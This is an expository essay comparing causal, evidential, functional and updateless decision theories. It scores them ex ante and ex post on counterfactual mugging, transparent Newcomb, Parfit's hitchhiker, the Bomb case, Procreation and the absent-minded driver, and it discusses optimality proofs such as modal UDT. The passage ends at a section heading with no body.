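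If we score a theory by the average amount of money its followers end up with, neither causal nor evidential decision theory weakly dominates the other. An orthodox causalist loses $0.25 on the seller's offer and an evidentialist loses nothing, but in Newcomb Coin Toss a causalist gains $1,000 and an evidentialist loses $1,000. Anyone who agrees with Ahmed about the coin toss can use John's red light as the example instead.

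These results do not rule out a third theory that does as well as the better of the two in each problem. FDT and UDT agents decline the seller's boxes, and in Newcomb Coin Toss they take the box for free instead of paying the fee. In Weatherson's game, a UDT agent compares whole strategies before she sees the coin, so she takes the 400 into account. She says "Up" after both heads and tails and averages 127. If the 400 were instead below 60, she would switch to "Down" after tails and average 42. She can do this only because she still cares, after seeing tails, about what she would have earned on heads.

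## Payoffs that depend on what a copy does in a situation that never occurs

Four well-known problems test whether it is reasonable to give up money for the sake of a situation that didn't arise, as the UDT agent does in Weatherson's game. In each, an agent learns from an observation exactly what each option will pay, and a predictor has already acted on a forecast of how she would respond to that observation. Her choice therefore has both an ex ante and an ex post score.

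### A coin that has already landed

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the predictor, called Omega, asks for the $100 if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega gives the $10,000 to anyone who would have paid after tails. Some tellings swap heads and tails. If Omega makes no mistakes, a policy of paying still has an expected value of $4,950 before the flip, and paying still costs $100 once the coin has landed tails.

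Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. The agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed, so she could not have signed a contract penalising her for refusing. She will never meet Omega again. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so she can't justify paying by appealing to a parallel world in which another version of her collects the $10,000.

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay and a UDT agent pays. The CDT agent refuses because paying can't change how the coin landed. The EDT agent has already conditioned on tails, and given tails, paying is evidence only that she is $100 poorer. The UDT agent ranks policies by her prior, in which heads still has a probability of one half. An FDT agent also pays if she uses Yudkowsky and Soares's equation, because its sum still includes the case of heads.

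Paying can be better ex ante even if Omega sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it predicts payers and refusers correctly with the same probability r. After heads, a payer gets the $10,000 with probability r and a refuser gets it with probability 1 − r. The ex ante expected gain from paying rather than refusing is 0.5 × (2r − 1) × $10,000 − $50, which is positive whenever r is above 50.5%.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game with the same structure and no Omega. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows her low cards, he will infer a high card whenever she doesn't show one. She then loses $1 on every high card, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows a card, Bob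 can only say ½, and she loses 25 cents every time. When Alice hides a low card, she therefore gives up 25 cents to reduce her loss on a high card she didn't draw. The example only requires Bob to be good at reasoning about her.

The ex ante score depends on what the prior includes. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Refusing is better once p is above about 33%. Other commenters objected that Omega's appearance is part of the problem and No-mega's isn't. That is a fair defence of Nesov's example, but it doesn't help an agent who must choose a policy before she knows whom she will meet. *Embedded Agency* raises the related difficulty that UDT makes sense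 only if the earlier self can foresee every situation.

For a causal reasoner, it also matters when the policy is chosen. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a Newcomb predictor that relies on the agent's DNA at birth. A CDT agent who chose a policy at any time after her birth would still choose to take both boxes. They avoid this by scoring policies evidentially, so that the prediction varies with the policy. The ex ante figures for the next three cases are calculated the same way.

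### Two full boxes and a lift out of the desert

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem, due to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. A predictor that is 99% accurate has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave behind the $1,000 in box A if she saw both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

A CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. An EDT agent does the same, because she has already seen the million and her choice can't be evidence about whether it is there. She would take only one box if box B were opaque. FDT and UDT agents take only box B and leave the $1,000.

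Before seeing the boxes, agents who would leave the $1,000 if they saw box B full can expect an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, because they find box B full 99% of the time and take the $1,000 from box A when it is empty. Agents who would take both boxes find the million only 1% of the time, so they can expect an average of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

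Once they reach the city, CDT and EDT agents have nothing to gain by paying, so they keep their money. Because they can foresee this in the desert, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves 99% of them behind. Their ex ante score is −$990,000. FDT and UDT agents pay and score 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems are equivalent, and the payoffs do match exactly once $1,001,000 is added to every outcome in the desert story. Yet many people think it is rational both to pay the driver and to take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people may judge the cases differently because the image of dying in the desert is vivid, or because it feels wrong to betray someone who has saved your life. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. A two-boxer can agree that the problems are equivalent but conclude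 instead that, without gratitude and reputation, there is no reason to pay the driver either.

They also point out that CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to leaving the $1,000 if they knew about the game in advance. An agent who predictably acts as if she had bound herself gets the same benefit without having to do so.

### A bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case in which the updateless choice looks much worse. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes that box she will slowly burn to death. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The predictor left a note saying she had predicted Right and had therefore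 put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left and burns. She reasons that if her procedure outputs "Left", it also did so in the simulation, so Left is almost certainly empty and taking it is free.

Suppose that burning to death is as bad for her as losing $1 billion. Before the prediction is made, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of $1 billion divided by a trillion trillion, or a quadrillionth of a dollar, while a policy of taking Right costs $100. Left has the lower expected cost unless burning is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

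### How the order reverses

The table gives the scores in all four cases. The ex post scores are for an agent who has seen tails, two full boxes, the city or the bomb.

| | Counterfactual mugging | Transparent Newcomb | Parfit's hitchhiker | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDT and FDT, ex ante | $4,950 | $990,010 | −$10,990 | just under $0 |
| CDT and EDT, ex ante | $0 | $11,000 | −$990,000 | −$100 |
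| UDT and FDT, ex post | −$100 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000,000 |
| CDT and EDT, ex post | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 | −$100 |

UDT and FDT strongly dominate CDT and EDT over these four problems if we score the agents ex ante, and the reverse is true if we score them ex post.

The ex post scores leave out how often agents get into these situations. In counterfactual mugging, an agent's policy doesn't affect this, because the coin lands tails half the time for everyone, but in the other three cases it has a large effect. Among agents who see two full boxes, CDT agents get $1,000 more, but only 1% of CDT agents see them. In Bomb, nearly every CDT agent finds the bomb and pays $100, while only one UDT agent in a trillion trillion finds it.

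Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, grants that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. He thinks the right test is instead which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them, and by that test CDT usually wins. He admits he can't prove his test is the better one.

MacAskill suggests accepting both halves of the table by applying CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. It could then be best to be the sort of person who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, even though defecting is the right act. Abram Demski, who defends updateless theories in the comments on MacAskill's essay, rejects this separation. He thinks the best decision procedure should follow the best policy, and that the best policy should consist of the best acts.

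### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill's objection to taking Left rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. MacAskill thinks every plausible decision theory should agree, because expected utility is a tool for handling uncertainty and here there is none. He expects some readers to object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical claim. He answers that anything in an agent's evidence has probability 1 for her, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work equally well.

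The principle applies to all four cases. It also forbids paying Omega, leaving behind the visible $1,000 and paying the driver, although these choices cost the agent only money. Anyone who thinks a purely selfish hitchhiker should pay must reject Guaranteed Payoffs, and needs another reason to take Right in Bomb.

Demski replies that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a well-specified way of getting agents into it. He calls this the problem's construction, and he would score agents on how they handle all of it. Bomb's construction includes the predictor's error rate, and therefore the overwhelmingly likely outcome that an agent who would take Left finds no bomb there. To Demski, an agent who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. If the problem specified only that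 Left means death and Right costs $100, an FDT agent would take Right. CDT and EDT agents would see no difference between that problem and MacAskill's.

The comparison with the gambler is of limited help because he can't take back his stake once the dice have landed, while the agent in Bomb can still take Right. Demski could answer that the predictor gives such good odds only to agents who wouldn't back out. That is true, but his disagreement with MacAskill is over whether it should matter to someone who already knows how the gamble turned out.

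MacAskill also objects to Demski's standard, expected utility under the prior. Suppose an agent initially thinks she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. MacAskill says that, judged by her prior, she should still choose avocado. Demski answers that this misdescribes the policy, because "choose whichever you turn out to like" has higher expected utility under the prior than "always choose avocado". An updateless agent does use what she learns, and in most situations she acts as she would if she had updated on it.

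The prior also matters a lot in Bomb. Suppose the agent thought beforehand that there was some chance c of finding a bomb in Left whatever the predictor predicted, perhaps because the story was a cruel trick. A policy of taking Left would then have an expected cost of about c × $1 billion, which is more than $100 once c is above one in ten million, so an updateless agent with that much doubt takes Right. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) also observes that almost any uncertainty about the set-up favours Right. Bomb is therefore an objection to the principle behind UDT and FDT, but it is poor evidence of how their followers would act if they faced a real bomb.

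### What the simulated copy sees

In the comments on MacAskill's essay, Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, asks what the simulated copy of the agent sees when it chooses, which Bomb doesn't specify. If the copy sees an empty Left box, it will take Left. An agent who then sees a bomb can tell that the predictor has made its one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. With this setup, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb, so UDT agrees with everyone else that an agent who sees the bomb should take Right.

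If the copy sees a bomb, UDT recommends Left, and the agent can't tell whether she is the copy. Dai thinks MacAskill's argument has some force here. Suppose she is selfish in what he calls an indexical way, caring only about whichever person is her. If she is the simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is the real person, Left will burn her. She should therefore take Right. UDT can't give her that answer, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me", which in effect makes her altruistic towards her copies.

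Another commenter pointed out that before she opened her eyes, even this selfish agent would have wanted to commit to taking Left. Dai agreed but said she could reply that she had made no such commitment. He wasn't sure how to answer her unless someone could show that her values were mistaken.

A commenter on *Critiques of FDT* points out a problem with the note. If the predictor always leaves a truthful note about her prediction, an agent can do the opposite of what she predicted. Every prediction about that agent will then be wrong, which makes the stated error rate impossible. One solution is to make notes extremely rare. An agent's response to a note then has almost no effect on what the predictor does, so an FDT agent who reads about a bomb takes Right. MacAskill's result requires a predictor who forecasts how the agent would respond specifically to a note announcing a bomb. The scores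 for Bomb in the table assume this kind of predictor. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem works the same way, since the prediction concerns only what the agent does when both boxes are full.

MacAskill says that an FDT agent takes Left "in the full knowledge" that she will burn. The post *Critiques of FDT* denies this because she might be the simulation, but this defence works only if there is a simulation. One commenter imagines a predictor who instead analyses the agent's brain and deduces what she will do. The agent then has no particular reason to think that she is a copy, but an FDT agent still takes Left. Her reason is the link between her procedure and the prediction, which doesn't depend on her being unsure who she is.

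Uncertainty about being a copy matters more to a causalist. It can lead her to take one box in Newcomb's problem, as Neal argued. Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that if the behaviour of predictors and copies varies smoothly with the agent's own policy, she can have beliefs about where she is that make the best ex ante policy acceptable to CDT. If their behaviour can change abruptly with her policy, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs of this kind will always make that policy acceptable.

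Other policies may also be acceptable, as in Bomb. Suppose the copy sees a bomb and the agent cares about what happens to the real person. If she expects to take Left, she should be almost certain that she is the copy, because the real person will almost never see a bomb. Taking Left then causes the predictor to leave the box empty. If she expects to take Right, the real person will see a bomb too, so she has about a 50% chance of being that person, and taking Left would mean risking her life to save $100. Whichever choice she expects to make looks best to her, so CDT with this kind of uncertainty allows her to take Left but doesn't require it.

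### A father who followed the same theory

In Bomb, taking Left at least has the better ex ante score. Schwarz thinks that in another case, Procreation, FDT agents do worse in every meaningful sense. A woman is deciding whether to have a child. She is certain that having one would make her miserable, but she would much rather live miserably than not exist. She also has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, there is a significant chance that she would never have been born. An FDT agent therefore has the child and is miserable, while a CDT agent with the same kind of father stays childless and is happy.

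Suppose a happy life is worth 100, a miserable one 90 and no life 0, and there is a 50% chance that the father faced the same choice. An FDT agent values having the child at 90 and staying childless at 0.5 × 100 = 50, so she has the child and scores 90. A CDT agent stays childless and scores 100. Her father had her because he followed FDT, and her own decision has no bearing on that, so she does better than the FDT agent both ex ante and ex post.

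One commenter on Schwarz's post objects that the two women face different payoffs, because only the FDT agent reasons that staying childless puts her existence at risk. A fairer comparison might give each woman a father who follows the same theory she does. Half of the CDT fathers would then face the choice and stay childless, so CDT would score 50 and FDT would still score 90. As with Newcomb's problem, the ranking depends on what else changes along with an agent's theory.

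In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn complains that Procreation punishes people for following FDT, whatever they decide. The blogger omnizoid answers that they could have followed CDT and stayed childless. Heighn replies that their only choice was whether to have a child, so following CDT was never an option. Lewis gave a similar defence of two-boxers, saying they never had a chance at the million. An FDT advocate who rejects that defence in Newcomb's problem needs to explain why it works in Procreation.

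Another commenter argues that the story is impossible. The daughter has a reason to have a child because her existence depends on what FDT recommends, but nothing in the story gives her father the same reason, so he can't have faced the same choice. Schwarz replies that he claimed only that the daughter has reason to believe her father faced the same choice, and that this belief might be false. Schwarz would change his mind if someone showed him a proper calculation of what FDT recommends, but such a calculation is hard to do without a general method for working out what depends on the theory's output.

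Schwarz and a commenter also worked out a simpler example in which no one's existence is at stake. On Monday, Alice gives Fred $20. On Friday, she asks for $9 back and convinces him that she would have given him only $10 if FDT recommended keeping the money in this situation. An FDT agent in Fred's position compares $11 for returning the $9 with $10 for keeping everything, so he returns the $9. A CDT agent keeps the whole $20.

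If Alice consulted CDT instead, she would give both Freds $10 and both would keep it, so CDT doesn't lose in the matching version. The commenter argues that the game is fair by any normal definition, because Alice gives every Fred the same amount, whatever theory he holds. An FDT advocate can reply that her gift depends on the FDT agent's decision but not on the CDT agent's, so the two agents face different payoffs. If that reply fails, Alice's game is a fair problem in which FDT loses, which Yudkowsky and Soares said they had been unable to construct.

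## When policies are scored from the prior, a best theory exists

Alice decides how much to give Fred by working out what FDT recommends, whichever theory Fred holds. Suppose we exclude such problems and consider only those in which an agent's expected payoff depends only on her own policy. If we also score every agent ex ante, one theory does at least as well as any other in every remaining problem. The proof takes only a few lines.

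### The argument

Each problem in the class considered here has a prior, a set of available policies and a function U that gives each policy's expected utility under that prior. The agent knows U. M is the theory that she should adopt a policy that maximizes U.

For any problem in the class and any rival theory T, the responses a follower of T would make to each possible observation form a policy, π′. A follower of M adopts a policy π* with U(π*) ≥ U(π) for every available π. Since π′ is available, U(π*) ≥ U(π′). This holds for every T and every problem in the class, so M is a top theory over the class. It also weakly dominates any theory whose followers fall short of the maximum in at least one problem.

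(Each problem must have a best policy. If an agent can name any whole number and receive that many dollars, every policy loses to some other. With finitely many policies this can't happen.)

UDT agents follow M if their probabilities give the right values of U. UDT therefore weakly dominates CDT and EDT over this class, since CDT and EDT agents score $4,950 less than UDT agents in counterfactual mugging and never score more in the other problems. The act-by-act version of FDT also does worse than UDT, because its followers cannot coordinate on different colours in the two numbered rooms.

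This result removes the need to check UDT against each new example in the class, whereas defenders of FDT still have to do this for fair problems. It also means that causal decision theory can't make up for scoring lower than UDT on one of these problems by scoring higher on another, as it can against evidential decision theory.

Critics reply that the result is nearly true by definition, since M's followers maximise U and we also score them by U. The same argument would rank CDT first if we scored each act by its causal expected utility after the agent's observations, and EDT first if we used expected utility conditional on the act. A causalist can accept the proof but deny that U measures rationality.

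MacAskill makes a related complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The claim that a theory "gets the most utility" could be about acts, agents or decision procedures, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares move between these. He draws a comparison with Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, which judges rules by their consequences but acts by whether they conform to the best rules, so the right act need not have the best consequences. UDT has the same structure, with policies in place of rules. The proof establishes which policy is best, but we need a further premise to conclude that an act is rational because it belongs to that policy.

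### What the argument assumes

The proof relies on four assumptions:

- The payoffs depend only on the agent's own policy. This admits Newcomb's predictor but not a mind reader who pays people for believing in EDT.
- The agent and whoever scores her use the same prior.
- The agent can work out U for every policy and find the highest value.
- No other agent adapts to her way of choosing.

The last assumption still allows a predictor to respond to her policy. As long as the same policy always gets the same response, U can take the response into account. But if another agent also chooses a policy based on what he expects from her, her policy has no definite value until we know how he reasons.

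It also matters which policies are available, as a well-known problem about a forgetful driver shows.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. To get home, he needs to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

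His policy must therefore give the same response at both intersections. If he always exits, he leaves at the first and gets 0. If he always continues, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. No fixed act will take him home. But suppose that he continues with probability p at each intersection, using a fresh random device each time. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so

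U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even a fair coin would give him 1.25.

He has to randomise on the road. If he tosses a coin in the bar to choose between "always exit" and "always continue", his expected payoff is an average of 0 and 1, which can't exceed 1. John Isbell proved in 1957 that in decision problems of this kind, some fixed policy does as well as any random one unless the agent can return to a situation she can't tell apart from an earlier one. M can reach 4/3 here only if its followers can choose random policies.

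The paradox arises when the driver reconsiders his plan at an intersection. Suppose he can't randomise and decided in the bar to continue. At an intersection, he is equally likely to be at the first or the second, so exiting now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is better than the motel. He wants to change his plan even though he has learned nothing, since he always knew he would reach an intersection. But if he is a driver who exits at intersections, he must be at the first one, where exiting is worth 0.

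Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. A driver who continues two-thirds of the time reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so he should think he is at the first with probability 3/5 when he finds himself at an intersection. If he holds that belief fixed and compares probabilities of continuing from here on, his plan is worth 1.6, while the best choice, continuing with probability 1/3, is worth 1.8. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, but that plan is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19, when he evaluates it in the bar.

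### Can the other theories find the best policy?

How well followers of CDT and EDT do in the driver's problem depends on how they form beliefs about where they are, so the problem alone doesn't defeat either theory. Two common rules for forming these beliefs take their names from a puzzle in which experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads, and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. A thirder gives each possible position a probability proportional to how often, on average, she would be in it, so on waking she thinks heads has a probability of 1/3. A halfer keeps the ordinary probability of each course of events and divides it equally among her positions within it, so her probability for heads stays at 1/2.

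Either theory can go with either rule. For the driver, the four combinations lead to these policies:

| Theory and rule | Chance of continuing | Ex ante score |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| CDT with halfing | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| EDT with thirding | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| EDT with halfing | 0.667 | 1.333 |

A CDT agent takes his behaviour at the other intersection as given. If he is a thirder and expects to continue two-thirds of the time, he values exiting now at 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. He values continuing at 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6. The 2 is his expected payoff from continuing at the first intersection, since he would then get home a third of the time and reach the motel otherwise. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the best policy.

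Thirding counts a trip with two decisions twice. This suits CDT because a CDT agent credits each decision only with what it causes at one intersection. An EDT agent already treats his decision as evidence of what he does at both, so if he is a thirder he double-counts the longer trips. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) includes a simpler example of this mistake. A sleeper chooses Left or Right whenever she wakes. Left pays 5 after heads, when she wakes once. Right pays 2 each time after tails, when she wakes twice. Before the toss, Left is worth 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 and Right is worth 1/2 × 2 × 2 = 2. If she is a thirder and follows EDT, then on waking she values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3, so she picks Right.

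A halfer who follows CDT has a different problem. Suppose each time the sleeper wakes, someone offers her a bet that pays $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs her $1 if it landed tails. Because she thinks heads and tails are equally likely, she accepts every time. She loses twice after tails, so on average she gets 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.45. Piccione and Rubinstein present a bet like this as a sort of money pump.

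They also prove that an ex ante optimal policy always passes the test the driver's policy passed. A thirder who expects to follow the policy and considers changing only what she does now will find no improvement. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proved a similar result for what she called memoryless Cartesian environments, in which an agent responds to each observation without remembering earlier ones. These environments include the driver's problem, and also Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging if the predictor works by running a copy of the agent.

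Taylor's proof starts from a small change to a policy that makes one act slightly more likely after a given observation and another slightly less likely. The effect on the ex ante score is the sum of the effects at each position where the agent makes that observation, weighted by how often she is there. Those weights are proportional to the thirder's probabilities. If the agent sometimes took an act that looked worse to a causal thirder, she could raise her ex ante score by taking it a little less often, so her policy couldn't have been optimal.

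The converse is false, because the test considers only small changes. Suppose the driver gets 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 at the end of the road. He should keep driving. But if he expects to exit whenever he can, he believes he is at the first intersection and that, if he continued, he would exit at the second and get 0. So he exits and gets 1. A driver who continues with probability 1/4 is indifferent at each intersection and may keep doing so, although his ex ante score is 7/8, the lowest any policy gives.

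Cooper and colleagues find the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma between twins. CDT with thirding allows one twin to defect every time, or to cooperate about 36% or about 88% of the time. The 88% policy has the highest ex ante score and the 36% policy has the lowest. They also restate a theorem of Oesterheld and Conitzer that explains how this can happen. When the problem contains only exact copies of the agent, CDT with thirding accepts a policy if and only if a small shift towards any act has no first-order benefit. This condition holds at a local maximum of the ex ante score, but it can also hold at a local minimum. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) likewise describes the causal value of a change as a first-order approximation, which may be unreasonable for large changes. CDT with thirding always accepts at least one policy, but that policy need not be a good one.

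The method can work even when predictors don't run exact copies. Cooper and colleagues consider a Newcomb predictor that is right 75% of the time. The agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin, simulates her if it lands tails, and fills the opaque box at random if it lands heads. A thirder then thinks there is a one-third chance that she is the simulation, which is more than enough to make her take one box. The model is exact only when the predictor could produce its behaviour by sampling her choices a fixed number of times.

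EDT with halfing can also lead an agent away from the ex ante best policy. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* includes a case in which this happens because her choice after one observation is evidence about her choice after a similar one. Without such correlations, and if no situation can recur without the agent noticing, EDT with halfing and CDT with thirding accept exactly the same policies, according to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023).

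So a causalist can defend the best policy once she has it, but her theory may not lead her to it. A UDT agent avoids this difficulty by comparing whole policies. That is an advantage, but it doesn't settle what the driver should think at the intersection. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued that he controls only his action at his current intersection. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask why he shouldn't treat a change of mind now as evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. They call commitment to the ex ante best policy the obvious normative rule, but say they are still confused about how to resolve the paradox.

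### Whose prior?

The driver knows the road, so nobody disputes his prior. In other problems, an agent and her scorer might disagree about the prior. Let q be the prior probability that the coin in counterfactual mugging lands on the side that wins the agent $10,000. With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth q × $10,000 − (1 − q) × $100, which is positive when q is above 1/101, or just under 1%. Suppose a UDT agent believes the coin is fair, but it lands on the winning side only 0.5% of the time. She agrees to pay and scores −$49.50 by the true odds, while a CDT agent refuses and scores $0. UDT no longer weakly dominates CDT if we score it with a prior its followers don't share.

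Philosophers can avoid this by agreeing to test theories only on agents with accurate beliefs, as Greene (2018) proposes in *Success-First Decision Theories*. The agents in his test assign probabilities that match the objective chances, have no limits on their reasoning, and receive payoffs that don't depend on which theory they hold. Greene suspects that even then no theory does best in every case, but he doesn't prove it. The argument for M refutes this suspicion for problems that supply a known U. His conditions also allow problems in which other agents adapt, and the argument doesn't apply to those.

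It is harder to say what an accurate prior would be when the prior has to come before all of an agent's evidence. This difficulty affects cohesive decision theory, which Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010 and which is UDT's closest relative in academic philosophy. A cohesive agent acts as she would have bound herself to act from the perspective of her initial credences. She considers comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she could face, and picks the one with the highest value of

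CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) · u(wᵢ),

where CS is the strategy, ic gives her initial credences and u(wᵢ) is the utility of possible world wᵢ. Meacham deliberately leaves open whether the colon stands for a causal or an evidential connection.

The theory improves on an earlier one by Edward McClennen, whose "resolute chooser" sticks to plans she has actually made. She takes one box if she heard about the game before the prediction and resolved to do so. But in the usual version, she first hears about the game when she faces the boxes, so she has made no resolution and takes both. A cohesive agent takes one box even then, because she does what she would have resolved to do if she had heard about the game earlier.

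Greene argues that this question may have no clear answer. He thinks a good theory should recommend smoking in the smoking lesion problem, so he reads the colon causally. Now suppose a near-perfect Newcomb predictor made its prediction at noon on July 1, 2017. If the agent chooses her strategy before then, one-boxing will cause the predictor to fill the box. If she chooses it afterwards, one-boxing just costs her $1,000. The initial credences come before all her evidence, including evidence about the date. So she has to judge, without any evidence, how likely it is that she is living before noon on that day.

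One-boxing is the better strategy only if that probability is above $1,000 / $1,000,000, or 0.001. Greene doubts that the probability has a definite value. Even if it does, the cohesive agent's choice would change if we moved the prediction towards the start of the period in which she might be living. He thinks the timing of the prediction shouldn't matter to someone deciding how many boxes to take.

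A defender of Meacham could read the colon evidentially and accept whatever follows about smoking. Greene suggests that FDT might solve the problem instead, since its followers ask what depends on the output of their decision procedure, not what happens after a certain date. Either way, the argument for M has a gap. Two people can agree on the prior, the payoffs and the available policies and still disagree about U, because they disagree about what would change if the agent had a different policy. The proof assumes an answer to that question, which is much of what CDT, EDT and FDT disagree about.

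### When the facts are mathematical

Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for doubt about mathematics, because, according to an objection MacAskill mentions, any probability function must assign certainty to all logical truths. This is a problem for an agent who is a computer program, since what she will do is also a mathematical fact. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate model of a deterministic agent gives probability 0 to every act she won't take, so expected utility conditional on such an act is undefined. Adding a little randomness doesn't fully solve the problem. They imagine an agent who will take the best act only if cosmic rays strike her circuits. Conditional on taking it, she would expect to have a damaged mind and to pay to have herself reset, but neither expectation is a reason to avoid the act.

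Mathematical uncertainty also makes it less clear what counts as ex ante. Suppose Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi, and pays if the digit is even. An agent who hasn't calculated the digit might give even odds and value a policy of paying at $4,950. For an agent who can calculate it instantly, the policy is worth either $10,000 or −$100, depending on the digit. Both agents can maximise U without error and still choose differently, because one prior includes more mathematical knowledge than the other.

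In the problem known as "agent simulates predictor", from the forum post *Example decision theory problem*, this puts the better mathematician at a disadvantage. A Newcomb predictor has modest computing power and the agent has a great deal. She knows the predictor's program, so she can run it and learn its prediction before she chooses. Whatever it predicted, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, so she takes both. The predictor can't simulate her, but it can reason that someone who knows its prediction will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty and she gets $1,000.

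She would do better if the predictor could establish that she would take one box whatever her calculation showed. An ordinary updateless agent ignores her observations when she values her policies, but she calculates the prediction from a program she already knows rather than observing it. If her prior includes the consequences of what she knows, U gives her $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking two. To get the million, she would have to value her policies as if she hadn't yet done the calculation. But she can't ignore all her calculations, because she needs some of them to work out U.

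### An optimality theorem for modal UDT

Fallenstein, developing a result proved with Soares and Kenny Easwaran, found a setting in which a version of UDT provably gets the best outcome even though it is part of the mathematics it reasons about. In this version, called modal UDT, both the agent and the problem are formulas in provability logic, which describes what a system of axioms can prove. The system is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, plus one axiom, φ. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, she checks each act in turn to see whether the system proves "if I take this act, I get this outcome". She takes the first act with such a proof, or a default act if there is none. No real computer could run this search, because it requires an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists.

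An agent who chooses by proving what each act would pay can end up taking the worse one. Suppose act A pays $10 and act B pays $5. If her axioms prove that she won't take A, they also prove "if I take A, I get $0", because in logic a false premise implies anything. She would then take B, which makes the premise false. Some designs prevent this by "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first looks for a proof that she won't take some act, and immediately takes that act if she finds one. If the axioms are true, no such proof can then exist. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen shows that for a class of simple agents who search for proofs in a known order, this is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour.

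Fallenstein's theorem covers problems with finitely many acts and outcomes in which each act leads to one outcome. The problems must also be "provably extensional", meaning that Peano arithmetic proves that two agents who act alike get the same outcome. For every such problem, there is a true axiom φ with which modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent could.

To prove this, let φ be the true statement of which outcome each act leads to. If the best available outcome is $10, the agent can prove of some act that it will give her $10. She would stop before finding this proof only if she had already proved that some act will give her a better outcome. She would then take that act and, since everything the system proves is true, get the better outcome. But no act leads to a better outcome, so no such proof exists.

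The axiom φ has the same role here as the assumption that the agent knows U. The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because Fallenstein proved only that each problem has a suitable axiom, which may differ from problem to problem. Later discussion suggested that a strong enough assumption about the consistency of arithmetic could replace an axiom describing the problem's payoffs, but how strong it must be still depends on the problem. Any version of modal UDT whose axiom is fixed in advance fails on some provably extensional problem designed to defeat it.

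## A problem that defeats any given theory, and attempts to exclude it as unfair

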